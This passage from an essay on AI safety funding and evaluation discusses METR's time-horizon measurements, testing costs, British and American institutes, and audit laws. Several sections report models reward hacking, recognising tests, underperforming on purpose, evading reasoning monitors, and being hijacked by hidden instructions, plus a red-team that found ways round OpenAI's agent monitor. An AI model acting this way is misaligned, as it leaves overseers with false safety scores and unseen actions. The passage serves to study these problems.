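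A company that wanted to publish its safety spending would have to decide what to count as safety. RLHF makes a model both safer and more useful, and a sandbox that contains a dangerous model also protects the company's secrets. A developer that used a broad definition could report a large safety budget without spending anything on the safety problems its customers never notice. Outside auditors could check whether a company used the same definition every year, but they would still have to decide whether to accept that definition.

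The public therefore does not know what share of compute or staff time the leading companies give to safety research, or whether OpenAI kept the resources it moved in August in place after training resumed. Companies could answer much of this by regularly publishing how much compute they used for each type of research. These figures would be more informative if they included the requests that management refused, because OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 revealed more about its priorities than its announcement had.

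## Testing AI models: evaluators, public institutes and required audits

Outsiders need tests to find out whether a particular model is dangerous, since even complete accounts of safety spending would not tell them. Tests, like safeguards, can fall behind the models. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show how much better one is than another, and evaluators have to build a harder test. Outside the companies, a few nonprofits and government institutes do much of this work, mostly with donations and public money. New laws and a White House agreement may soon add auditors paid by the developers.

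### Measuring a model in human hours

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) produces the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

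METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the time people take to complete the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. The professionals have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and somebody who knew the project might need much less.

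Each model attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, t. If h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, the curve can be written as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

If the horizon is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

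In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could mean a true one of anywhere from about four to 23. Counting people's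 failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people half an hour were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

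### Why harder tests cost more

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models were close to exhausting even the enlarged set. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

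In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. November's upper figure of 27 hours is fairly close to the January forecast, though METR had changed the tasks since then. Evaluators will have trouble knowing which forecast to believe if they cannot distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 66.

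Longer tasks make it more expensive to time people doing them. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts at each task, half of all attempts succeed, and testers cost $100 an hour. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, timing a one-hour task costs $600 and timing a 27-hour task costs $16,200. Timing a hundred of the longer tasks would cost about $1.6 million. The wage and the success rate are invented, but whatever they are, the human time needed to test the best models grows tenfold a year if their horizons do. METR can avoid some of this cost by estimating the times instead of measuring them, but this makes the results less certain.

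Running and checking the tests takes time too. In theory 1,000 runs take about a day, but equipment fails and some tasks are faulty. Staff must also check for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing mark without doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. OpenAI reportedly gave some testers only a few days in 2025.

### Work that a program cannot mark

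Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but many important jobs don't. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The November study included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

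AI agents can take over much of the programming that goes into building more capable models. If they cannot yet design a good test, the supply of tests still depends on a small number of people, which could contribute to the lag. The improvement in the ratings suggests that this dependence may not last, but experts would still have to judge whether the new tests measured anything useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. METR didn't make the extrapolations, so the gap is not evidence of a mistake in its measurements, but it is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model. An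 evaluator who wants to know whether a model could do dangerous work unaided needs tests that resemble that work, and those tests are the hardest to build and mark.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests can also give misleading results if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model takes an improper action in 10% of real tasks but only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will observe a rate of 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of them but is otherwise identical, the observed rate falls to about 1.5%, so the model appears almost twice as safe even though its behaviour in real tasks has not changed.

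Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of detecting when it was being evaluated. Scores from two generations of models may therefore not be comparable, even on the same test.

A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and tested the model. Reviewing a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning is informative, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read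 its reasoning.

The problem of models recognising tests is well defined, which was one of the conditions that favoured work on the ship's compass. Researchers can try to make tests look more like ordinary use, or look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. Developers have a reason to fund this work because they need to know how their models behave with customers, but they also have a reason not to, because a better test may turn a good safety score into a bad one.

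### Public testing in Britain and the United States

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce the government set up in 2023 and took the name AI Safety Institute that November. It tests powerful models before their release, does its own research and gives grants. It has said its team includes more than 100 technical staff.

In October 2025, the British science and technology department published plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. With models' abilities growing as fast as METR reports, a flat budget would have meant testing a smaller share of them.

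A year later the government changed its mind and announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). HM Treasury did not specify which years the money covers. If it covers the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's budget rises from £60 million to £100 million a year. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that the same government budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

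The Treasury argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. In Hughes's terms, it treated weak security as a reverse salient. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently been involved in security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure to act. The government already knew in 2025 that AI could be dangerous but planned no increase in funding then, so the incidents are a more likely reason for the timing than the Treasury's economic argument.

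The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its first funding from Congress, in March 2024, was up to $10 million, about an eighth of the £60 million a year that Britain later planned. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. It also set up a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits, including METR, so its budget doesn't cover all the expertise it draws on.

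### New names, partly new work

Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to be the industry's main contact in government, to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

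Britain's institute changed its grants less than its name. Before the renaming, it had offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic safety", or how society can withstand AI's effects. Soon after the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit per project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* says the fund covers the misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems from failure. These topics overlap with the earlier programme.

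The institute launched its largest research programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, after its change of name. The project is an international fund for alignment research that started with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million each. Its partners included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million, which helped take the fund to £27 million. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Alignment has little to do with security in the usual sense, so ministers evidently did not use the new name to stop that work.

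The fund totals about $36 million, less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been the British institute's chief scientist, so donors may also be competing with governments for the same people.

The American change seems to have affected priorities more. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable than leading American models and easier to manipulate into acting against their users. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The institute was already working on that problem before its name changed. Staff could use the same methods for a new political purpose, but research that does not serve that purpose, such as work on bias, has probably lost support. No detailed public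 accounts show how much money moved between topics in either country.

### What developers must do, and by when

Three state laws and one voluntary agreement give American developers reasons to document or test their safeguards.

| Measure | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
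| White House accord (voluntary) | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 |

The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

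At the start of December 2026, only the Californian law was fully in force. New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the White House's deadline, but that does not guarantee that the audits will be completed. The government plans to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards.

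The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company may still worry that breaking the law will lose it customers or lead to lawsuits, and a published violation could help a court find it negligent.

### Will audits pay for research?

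Sulphur regulations created a market for scrubbers, and fire insurers paid for electrical testing. Required audits could likewise give evaluators regular customers. An organisation that now depends on a few donors could hire staff for several years and spread the cost of a difficult test over many audits. Auditors might also compete to find dangers that others missed, if buyers or regulators rewarded them for it.

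The sulphur and car-exhaust laws required results that existing technology could not deliver cheaply, or at all. A law that requires only an annual audit is different, because a company can comply using existing tests. California and New York require a developer to publish its own safety framework. If auditors only check whether the company followed that framework, they will need people who can read records and interview staff, but hardly any new science.

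The market may also be too small to support much research. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $10 million a year, auditors would take in $60 million. That is less than the British institute's ordinary budget, and auditors would spend most of this income on carrying out the audits. An auditor would have little reason to spend its profits on a better test that competitors could copy or that made its clients look worse. The insurers who paid for electrical testing had a stronger incentive to improve it, because they lost money if a faulty switch passed.

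Routine compliance therefore seems the more likely result at first. It would still be useful, because auditors don't need a new theory of alignment to report that a company skipped its own tests, and regular checks could stop developers from quietly abandoning safeguards under commercial pressure. But this would mainly promote the adoption of existing safeguards, and may not bring much research investment.

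Legislators could change this by writing rules for the case where no adequate test exists. Suppose a developer could not release a model until an independent auditor accepted evidence that it would behave the same way in use as in testing. Without a method for detecting when a model recognizes a test, developers could not sell their models, so they would have reason to pay for such a method. None of the four measures in the table creates such a requirement. A strict version could do harm if the required evidence were impossible to get, since companies would then put their effort into weakening the rule.

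### Who pays, and what evaluators may see

METR runs on donations, but the companies it evaluates give it free tokens and access to their models. This support is less of a conflict of interest than a fee would be, but METR could not do much of its work without it.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to the company but had to accept its right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying that these confidential details might speed up its competitors' work. METR could say where redactions affected its findings, and it published its highest-level conclusions freely. According to Newsroom America, one of these was that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

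Anthropic's reason may be sincere. If AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a detailed account could help competitors do the same, which might be dangerous. But readers have to take METR's word for a disputed conclusion that other researchers cannot check. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A public institute could review the same material confidentially and give a second opinion.

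Giving outside researchers access to a company's internal systems can lead directly to better safeguards. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR describes how one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that an auditor with access only to the finished model could not have found. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs on its most capable models.

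Good access may not be enough when companies choose and pay their auditors. There are so few large developers that a firm auditing three of them could lose a third of its income by offending one. Steamboat inspectors faced the same pressure under the 1838 law.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that a plant met the limit when it did not. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Illinois or the federal government could likewise collect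 fees from AI developers and assign the auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder with AI than with pollution, because a second auditor would need the same access to the company and there is no agreed way to take the measurements.

Public institutes avoid the problem of fees, as the Franklin Institute did when the Treasury paid for its boiler experiments, but governments have their own reasons to please AI companies. In the budget that gave Britain's institute another £120 million, the government also announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI biosecurity laboratory. At list price, the credits are worth up to twice the £100 million the government is putting into the laboratory, though they cost the companies less than that price to provide. Both companies also contribute to the Alignment Project. If the institute published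 a critical report on either company's models, the government would be criticising a company it relied on for help elsewhere.
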